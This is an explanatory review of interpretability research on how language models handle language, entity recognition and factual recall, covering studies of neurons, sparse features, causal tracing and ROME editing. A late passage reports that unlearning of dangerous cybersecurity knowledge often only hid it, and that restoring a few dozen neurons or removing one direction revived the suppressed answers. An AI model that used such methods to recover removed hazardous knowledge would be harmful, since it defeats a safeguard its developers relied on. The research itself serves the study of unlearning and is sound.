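Models usually perform worse in languages with little training text. If language neurons held the model's ability in a language, increasing their activations might help. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages with the target language's neurons fixed at various values.

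The table shows results for Llama with neurons selected by LAPE. In XNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is accuracy in percent. In XQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, and the score is the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Task and language | Unchanged | Neurons at their average | Neurons at zero |
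|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

Activating the neurons improved results only slightly at best, and it ruined the score for exact answers in Chinese. A score that gives credit for partly correct Chinese answers fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were probably close. Training only the language neurons did not help either, and gave about the same results as training random ones.

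Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also have other functions, which a fixed activation disrupts. Another, simpler reason may be that a Hindi sentence already gives the model plenty of evidence of its language, so a stronger signal doesn't help the model reason about the content.

They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does not significantly reduce task performance. That holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where Hindi lost 15 points in Llama and Vietnamese fell from 39 to 13 in Mistral Nemo. XNLI requires only a choice among three labels, while XQuAD requires exact words from a passage. We would expect this difference if the neurons mainly handle the words of a language and the shared layers do most of the reasoning. Setting neurons to zero had less effect when they were chosen by the study's alternative method, but that method's formula, as printed, gives every neuron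 the same score of 10%, so those results are hard to interpret.

Transfer could still occur through neurons that languages share. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) studies these neurons and reports that similar languages did not always share many neurons in BLOOM.

### Language, vocabulary or script

French text differs from English text in its words and often in its subject matter, so a neuron that fires on French text could be responding to either. Subject matter is a particular concern with Wikipedia, whose language editions cover somewhat different topics. The European Parliament text used for the Pythia neurons reduces this problem. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that neurons for a culture are largely separable from those for its language, with some overlap.

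Vocabulary is harder to separate from language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addressed this in Gemma 2 2B by placing the same noun after text in different languages. A prefix in another language lowered the activation of the noun's own language feature, so the feature depends on context as well as on the current word. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found a neuron that fires on "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages. Their French neuron, however, also fires on French names in non-French text.

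These tests rule out a detector that looks only at the current word, but a neuron that counts typical French words nearby would pass them. Separating the language from its written form requires changing the form and keeping the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, did this by converting sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters. They selected language neurons separately for the original and the converted text, and measured the overlap between the two sets A and B as

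J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In Llama-3.2-1B the overlap was typically below 0.3. Even removing the accent marks from Hindi in Latin letters produced a largely different set. The neurons for converted text had almost no overlap with those for English either, so the model was not simply treating it as English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap with the original set often exceeded 0.7.

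Most neurons selected by LAPE therefore respond to written forms rather than to a language itself. Consistent with this, when Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 answered in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese, and Traditional Chinese is the same language written in different characters.

The overlap figures may exaggerate the split, because a neuron that fires somewhat less on converted text can miss the selection threshold and count as absent. The conversion was also automatic, so its spelling may differ from how people informally write Hindi in Latin letters. But larger models could translate the converted text fairly well, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the low overlap.

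A minority of neurons appeared in both sets, and their activations predicted a language's family, grammar and sound system better than the activations of script-bound neurons did. They are the best candidates for neurons that represent a language itself. But when Verma and colleagues swapped their average activations between Hindi and English in the 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity changed by only about 5%. Swapping the average activations of neurons specific to the original script had much larger effects, raising perplexity by 50% for English.

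In the test of script-specific neurons for Hindi, perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value in the small model but rose to 7.74 times in Llama-3-8B. The researchers attribute the fall to a switch into English, but that switch should make Hindi test sentences harder to predict.

They conclude that generation depends most on neurons that survive changes to the surface of the text. The main support is the shuffling experiment, in which setting the neurons that survived shuffling to zero multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. But a neuron that survives shuffling responds to words in any order, as a vocabulary detector would. In the script experiment, the neurons tied to the surface had the larger effect.

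## From a name to the kind of thing it names

To identify Michael Jordan as a basketball player, a model has to recognise the combination of names, because most people called Michael or Jordan are not basketball players. In contrast, each French word in a text adds to the evidence that the text is in French. There is also no rule for deriving Jordan's profession from his name, as there is for working out the meaning of "not terrible", so the model must have memorised it.

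*Fact Finding* (2023), a study by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined this step in Pythia 2.8B. The researchers collected the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one solved example (Tiger Woods and golf), then named a new athlete and ended with "plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, so its accuracy on this set is 100% by construction. The threshold reduces the number of lucky guesses, but a few may remain.

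### Reading the sport at the end of the name

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced each component's output with its output for an athlete in a different sport and measured the direct effect on the logits. A few attention heads had large effects. These heads attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already have been represented at that token.

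Head 20 of layer 16 was the most important attention head. A head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so the researchers could multiply this head's weights by the unembedding vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear readout with one score per sport. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this readout, applied at the end of the name, accuracy fell only to 98%. Unlike a trained probe, which might have memorised the athletes, this readout comes from weights that the model uses to answer, so it is evidence that the sport is both readable and used by the model.

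The readout was already about 90% accurate after layer 6 (counting from 0). It still worked, with slightly lower accuracy, when the input was only the athlete's name. The model seems to look up the sport whenever the name appears, even if the text doesn't mention sport.

### Five MLPs as a lookup table

Attention in layers 0 and 1 moves information from the earlier tokens of the name to the last one, and ablating either layer ruined the lookup. But when the researchers replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, the lookup still worked almost as well. This leaves the rest of the lookup to a stack of MLPs working on a single vector.

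For a two-token name, the vector entering this stack is close to a plain sum:

x = F(first name) + S(surname) + c

F and S are fixed tables with one vector per token, and c is a constant. The tables use different directions, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only the embedding of a single token and is in effect a second embedding table.

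No linear readout g can reliably extract the sport from such a sum, because

g(Michael Jordan) + g(Tim Duncan) = g(Michael Duncan) + g(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score high for basketball, at least one of the swapped names must score high too. The same obstacle arises with "not terrible". With the later attention removed, the necessary nonlinear step has to come mainly from the MLPs.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy on the sport |
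|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Linear readout in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Also only the name as input, and no attention after layer 1 | 94% |
| Also no MLPs after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also no MLP 1 | 81% |

Some names partly reveal the athlete's sport. A probe trained on the joined tokens, before any lookup, was right about 50% of the time on athletes left out of its training data, compared with 33% for guessing. MLPs 2 to 6 account for most of the rise from there to over 80%. This is better evidence that MLPs produce a general feature than any from the work on sentiment or truthfulness. "Plays basketball" is also about as general as a feature can be, since the names it covers need not share any wording.

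MLP 1 contributes little to identifying which sport an athlete plays. According to Google DeepMind, it seems to help the later heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete, and so whether there is a sport to extract. Identifying the kind of entity would then be a separate step from identifying the sport, but the researchers mention this role only in a footnote and give no figures.

### Two explanations that failed

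A single neuron could recognise one athlete with the activation ReLU(M + J − 1), where M is 1 for the first name "Michael" and J is 1 for the surname "Jordan". One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the researchers considered a version with superposition, in which each neuron recognises several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for Tim Jordan, but few other neurons would, so the error would have little effect on their combined output.

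If this were right, the five MLPs would work independently, but predictions got worse when the researchers averaged out the connections between them, especially those from MLP 2. The same neurons would also supply everything the model has memorised about an athlete. To test this, the researchers ablated the neurons of the five MLPs one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. How much a neuron mattered for one fact was at most weakly correlated with how much it mattered for another, except for a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games.

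They also measured whether the neurons that write the sport are the ones that recognise the name. For a neuron with activation a, they computed

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither)

using averages over many names. The excess is 1 for a neuron that fires only when both parts match, 0 for one that simply adds them up, and −1 for one that fires when either matches. By comparing the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, the researchers could see how much of the combining the neuron did itself. For the typical athlete, this accounted for only 23% of the combined effect on the sport readout. The rest reached these neurons from earlier MLPs. The researchers warn against leaning heavily on such a complicated measure, but together the three tests make the simple story very hard to keep.

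A probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly through the early layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. This does not fit the alternative hypothesis, "hash and lookup", in its pure form. Under that hypothesis, early MLPs scramble the name, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith end up with unrelated vectors, and later MLPs map each scrambled vector to a sport. Pure scrambling would treat every name alike and reveal nothing about the sport.

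The MLPs do break up the sum, though. Most of the MLP outputs scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 0 means the equation for the swapped names still holds and 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the real pair than arbitrary names are. MLPs with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training strengthened the effect. The MLPs may therefore combine scrambling and lookup, but the researchers found this explanation almost impossible to refute, which makes it a weak one.

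Neuron 6045 in layer 5 did stand out, separating baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.893. Setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already present, since its input and output vectors point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.456). It also fired on the "External" of "External Links" in Wikipedia text, so it doesn't respond only to baseball.

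### Why the researchers stopped

The Google DeepMind team gave up on a full account of the lookup after six or seven months of full-time work. It attributes the failure to the nature of the task. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help to work out Donovan Mitchell's team. If a task is pure memorisation, no general property of the input helps to solve it, so there is no reason to expect the network to compute one as an intermediate step.

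Each neuron would then have only a trivial description, a list of its activations such as "3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge". The network's output would be a sum of thousands of such lists that happens to be highest for the right sport for each name. That description is exact but no more informative than the original table of athletes and sports.

This is a good reason to expect no meaningful intermediate steps, but it doesn't prove that there are none. The task is not quite pure memorisation, because some names hint at the sport. With only 1,500 athletes and about 50,000 neurons, many different descriptions of the system would also fit the data equally well. The argument applies only to how the MLPs reach the category. The category itself is easy to read at the end, and the researchers recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box and studying how later layers use the category.

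### Early MLPs fill a name with related words

The athlete study covers one property of one kind of person. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already looked at a much wider range of names in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

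They applied the logit lens at the last token of the name and took the 50 top-scoring tokens, T. They also collected Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and removed common words, which left a set A of related tokens. Their measure is the share of the 50 that are related:

attributes rate = |T ∩ A| / |T|

In the middle and upper layers, the rate rose to nearly 50%. Averaging the name's token embeddings gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

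Geva and colleagues looked for the source by setting the outputs of one kind of sublayer to zero at the last token of the name, for ten layers in a row. Removing the early MLPs cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends. Zeroing ten MLPs is a drastic intervention, and some of the drop may come from losing basic information about the word, if GPT-2's first MLP also works as an extra embedding table. But the gap between MLPs and attention is large, and it fits the athlete study well.

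The measure counts related words rather than true facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", and its top tokens for the Roman Republic include "Athens". The early MLPs may be adding a general region or subject area as much as facts about the specific person or thing named. The specific answer is usually far from the top. In cases where an attention head later extracted it, its average rank in the name's own vector was about 1,000th.

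The division of labour may not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important for factual recall in GPT-style models, but found that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. The evidence for enrichment by MLPs is therefore strongest for older designs.

### Features for known and unknown names

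A broader category than "athlete" is "things the model can recall facts about". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this category in Gemma 2, using players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For each feature, they compared how often it fired on known and unknown entities. The score of a "known" feature for entity type t is

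s(t) = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown ones

and they selected the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This favours features that work for every type over features that work very well for one. Features in the early layers tended to be specialised, and the general ones appeared in the middle layers.

The chosen "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the matching "known" feature fires on the real versions. "Turquoise Submarine" consists of ordinary words, so the "unknown" feature can't be detecting only odd spellings. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features fired more often and the "known" features fired less often.

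### What steering does to refusals and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model but tested them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction made it refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

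The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, far outside anything the model would normally encounter. Removing the direction is more convincing. The researchers adjusted every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction d, which has length 1:

W_new = W − (W dᵀ) d

Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model seems to depend on this direction when it declines to answer, even though the base model had learned the direction before chat training.

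Steering also affected later attention heads that extract attributes. These heads normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one, but adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. The feature may therefore interfere with recall as well as trigger a refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and, for general readers, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describe a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known entities suppress this refusal. When Anthropic's researchers activated such features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess. They suggest that some hallucinations arise naturally in this way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model can't recall the requested fact.

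Later work has questioned how closely recognising a name is tied to acting on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a linear probe separated made-up entities from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along the probe's direction barely changed the model's behaviour. If anything, steering made fabrication worse, which the paper attributes to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer. A different direction controlled refusals but detected made-up entities only weakly. Across four models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20, or an angle of about 80 degrees. Rotating the probe's direction by 15 degrees towards the other raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%.

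A perfect score at layer 5 is a little suspicious, because invented names can differ from real ones in spelling or word choice. The result doesn't contradict the Gemma experiments, which chose a single sparse feature rather than the best possible detector. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two Gemma features, in layers 13 and 15, and separates what steering can do from what the model itself uses. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) measures familiarity as a matter of degree, including in the Polish model Bielik. This extension is sensible because the original study sorted entities into only two groups and discarded the cases in between.

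### Whether MLPs produce the sense of familiarity

The Gemma features came from the residual stream, so either attention or MLP sublayers could have produced them. Claude's features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which links them more closely to the MLPs, but only as far as the transcoder reproduces the MLPs accurately.

A minor result in the athlete study gives more direct evidence. The Google DeepMind team recombined the athletes' first names and surnames, which produced thousands of names, mostly of unknown people, from the same tokens. The MLPs' output vectors were longer for the known names than for the unknown ones, even in MLP 1. No single token can explain that difference, so the early MLPs must respond to the combination of tokens.

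A longer vector is not enough to establish a "known" feature. Nobody in that study traced it to a refusal, and Pythia was not trained to refuse. In Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues' removal experiment changed every matrix at once, including those of the attention heads. Changing only the MLPs' output matrices would show how much of the "unknown" signal the MLPs write.

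## Whether facts are stored in MLP sublayers

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so a model that completes it correctly must get the answer from its weights. Many papers say that the MLP sublayers store such facts. This can mean three different things:

- The model needs its MLP weights to recall the fact.
- The fact has a location, such as one layer or a few neurons.
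- Changing the weights at that location changes the fact and nothing else.

None of these claims implies the next. A model could need its MLPs to recall facts even if every fact were spread across all of them. A fact could be stored in specific weights that also store many other facts, so that nobody could change it alone. Editing one layer could change the model's answer even if the fact is stored in another. The athlete study by Google DeepMind supports only the claim that recall needs MLPs, since the researchers could not explain how the neurons store any particular athlete's sport.

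### Knowledge neurons

The idea that a few neurons hold a fact comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored how much each MLP neuron at the position of the blank contributed to the probability of the right answer. The later study of "truth neurons" used the same kind of formula. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum. They then discarded neurons that did not recur across wordings of the same fact, since those might respond only to the phrasing.

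This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the recurrence threshold for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead selected neurons by how active they were, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Since the answer keeps about 71% of its probability without its knowledge neurons, much of what produces it must be elsewhere in the model.

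Some of these neurons may represent a relation more than a specific fact. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared 0.09. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the two texts that activated the neurons most both contained the phrase "the capital and largest city". A text that called Dublin an iconic destination activated them much less. Neurons that represented capital cities in general would respond the same way.

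### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in models that generate text from left to right, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers record its internal vectors.
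2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", so that the model tends to lose the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer.

The effect of the restored vector is

effect = P(Seattle | noise, vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts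 the next word.

A further test makes it less likely that a restored MLP output helps only by identifying the subject again. The researchers restored the residual stream at a token while holding all MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, but restoring a later layer helped almost as much as before, so the MLPs in between must add something the answer depends on. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no comparable difference. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on the newer Gemma-2-2B and found the largest gap between MLPs and attention in layers 3 to 10.

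Together with the experiments in which Geva and colleagues removed early MLPs, this is good evidence that these models need MLPs to recall facts, though Qwen-based models may rely more on attention.

Dai and colleagues found their neurons mostly in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues point to the middle layers of GPT-2. The two results come from different tokens as well as different models. Dai and colleagues searched at the blank, where the model fills in the answer, whereas the strongest MLP effects in GPT-2 were at the end of the subject's name. Both could be right if a model retrieves the fact at the name and makes the answer more likely at the blank.

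### One edit, step by step

If a middle MLP stores the fact, it should be possible to change the fact there. Meng and colleagues tried this with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the matrix W_out of one MLP, written W below. They treat this matrix as a table. The list of all the neurons' activations, k, serves as the key, and the MLP's output, Wk, as the value. (For Geva and colleagues, a key was the input vector of a single neuron.)

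Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris.

1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "The Space Needle". They average the activations at the last token to get k\*.
2. **Find the new value.** They search for an output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. No weights change at this stage.
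3. **Solve for the weights.** They look for the matrix that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

The solution is

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, on Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, as required. For any other text, with activations k, the output changes by

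s (v\* − Wk\*), where s = ((C⁻¹k\*) · k) / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

so s is the share of the edit that leaks into that text. Take a layer with two neurons, where the first usually fires twice as strongly as the second and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If both neurons have activation 1 for the Space Needle, C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). Another subject that activates only the first neuron, also at 1, gets a share of 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Without C the share would be 50%. The correction puts most of the change on the neuron that is usually less active, where it affects fewer other texts.

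ROME's update moves the output vectors of potentially every neuron in the layer along one direction, Λ, by different amounts, rather than finding and rewriting a few "Space Needle neurons". These shifts leave a regular pattern that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in percent. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

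| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely worked, while ROME changed the answer almost every time and had little effect on answers about similar subjects. ROME's edits also changed related statements. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine, but it still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field, as before. Human raters found the text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text generated after a constrained form of ordinary training.

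Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts.

### Whether a successful edit locates the fact

Averaged over many facts, the layers that tracing identifies agree with the layers where editing works. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. But edits in layers 4 to 9, the usual range for GPT-J, worked even for the many facts whose largest tracing effects were elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

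At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The last two figures overstate the case. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

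One proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream adds up the outputs of all the layers, so a strong new contribution from one layer can override an answer that comes from several others. ROME searches for such a contribution by choosing v\* for its effect on the final prediction. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer supplied the original answer.

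Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact, so Hase and colleagues' result contradicts Meng and colleagues' method of choosing a layer more than their theory. The two groups disagree about why layers might be interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that a transformer's layers can be reordered with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which would make Hase and colleagues' own explanation surprising.

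Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where an editor can best intervene. On this view, tracing still supports the claim that MLPs help recall facts, but successful edits can't confirm the location that tracing suggests.

### Token patterns or knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues made a more basic objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between words like "this" and "these". They found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared in every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Switching it off also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. The grammar neurons were about as concentrated as those for facts, and were in the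 same top layers.

But switching these neurons off rarely changed BERT's choice. In the most affected of the four reported grammar tests, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that these neurons reflect how often words occur together, and that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

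The grammar result shows that the search for knowledge neurons isn't specific to facts, so finding these neurons reveals little about how facts differ from other regularities. But it doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts. A neuron for the general idea of "more than one" should also affect "scattered", because "scattered" usually describes more than one thing. Such a general feature would help BERT with its task of predicting likely words.

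Niu and colleagues also cite edits that fail to carry over to related prompts. After ROME changed the treatment for a "toothache" from a dentist to a lawyer, GPT-2 XL still gave a dentist as the treatment for "tooth pain". After another edit made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still began a sentence with "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". They also report an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who changed the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. If that edit carried over, the model should no longer output that he studied in Dublin. Edits generally passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for tests that only reworded the edited fact.

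These failures are strong evidence against the claim that changing one location in the model changes the fact. Editing one MLP often leaves the fact's consequences unchanged. The name "Watts Humphrey" may still activate neurons for Dublin in other layers, or the model may retrieve the city separately from the university.

These inconsistencies are weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact. ROME computes its key from "toothache" and limits the edit's effect on texts with different activations, which may include "tooth pain". The unedited model recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and even "odontalgia", so the inconsistency came from the edit. Meng and colleagues had also warned that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. They think the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence, in which case changing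 both takes two edits.

The dispute is partly about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues expect a known fact to hold when it is restated with synonyms or reversed. Beckmann and Queloz ask for a learned connection between features, such as one between the concept of Michael Jordan and that of a basketball player, and they treat this as a form of understanding. An MLP could meet Beckmann and Queloz's condition and still fail some of Niu and colleagues' tests, but it would not meet the condition if it connected only particular strings of tokens.

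### Dozens or hundreds of neurons per fact

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that individual neurons are more consistent in what they write than earlier work assumed. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the paper describes facts as distributed but still readable.

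新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the work, reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, removing the fact took between 44 and 273 neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 460,000 MLP neurons, so 273 would be less than 0.1% of them. That is still far more than the four or so knowledge neurons per fact in BERT. The two results don't really conflict, because Dai and colleagues had tuned their search to return a few neurons, and switching those off seldom removed the answer.

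In one test, the researchers intervened on the neurons behind a model's answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author. Perhaps the intervention removed what distinguished García Márquez, while other neurons still supplied something like "Latin American writer". If so, recall depends partly on general features that together narrow down the answer, and no single neuron needs to hold the whole fact.

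This makes it harder to change one fact alone. A neuron that promotes Latin American writers probably helps answer many other questions about books, so removing it would affect those answers too. A fact can have a location, in that a small set of neurons accounts for its recall, and still share all of those neurons with other facts.

### Facts that remain after the answer changes

An edit or further training can also change an answer without removing the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models whose developers had tried to make them unlearn dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

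In the usual test of unlearning, the model chooses among the letters A to D. According to 新智元, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again.

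For two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction that unlearning had added to the model's internal vectors on cybersecurity questions. The right answer then ranked first 72% to 84% of the time, up from 32% to 47%. That would be hard to explain if unlearning had erased the facts from the weights. Preference training against toxicity likewise left the toxic output vectors in place.

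Even without any editing, a model can store a fact and fail to recall it. A study by Google Research and the Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95% to 98% of the tested facts but fail to recall about a third without extra reasoning, according to *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026). This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it does not show where the facts are stored. But it means a wrong answer after an intervention on an MLP is weak evidence that the fact has gone.

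### How many facts fit in one MLP

Facts may also share neurons because there are too few neurons to go round. Suppose an MLP has to match F names with F possible answers, one each. Picking one answer out of F takes about log₂ F bits, so the whole table takes about F log₂ F bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block with one kind of gated MLP can come within a constant factor of this limit. The number of MLP parameters W it needs is

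W = Θ(F log F)

where Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. The result assumes that the vectors for the names are spread evenly in all directions and that attention does not add too much noise.

The theorem doesn't give the number of bits per parameter, but one bit makes a simple example. Each MLP in the BERT model that Dai and colleagues studied has two matrices of 768 by 3,072 numbers, or 4,718,592 parameters. At one bit each, the layer could hold F facts where

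F log₂ F = 4,718,592

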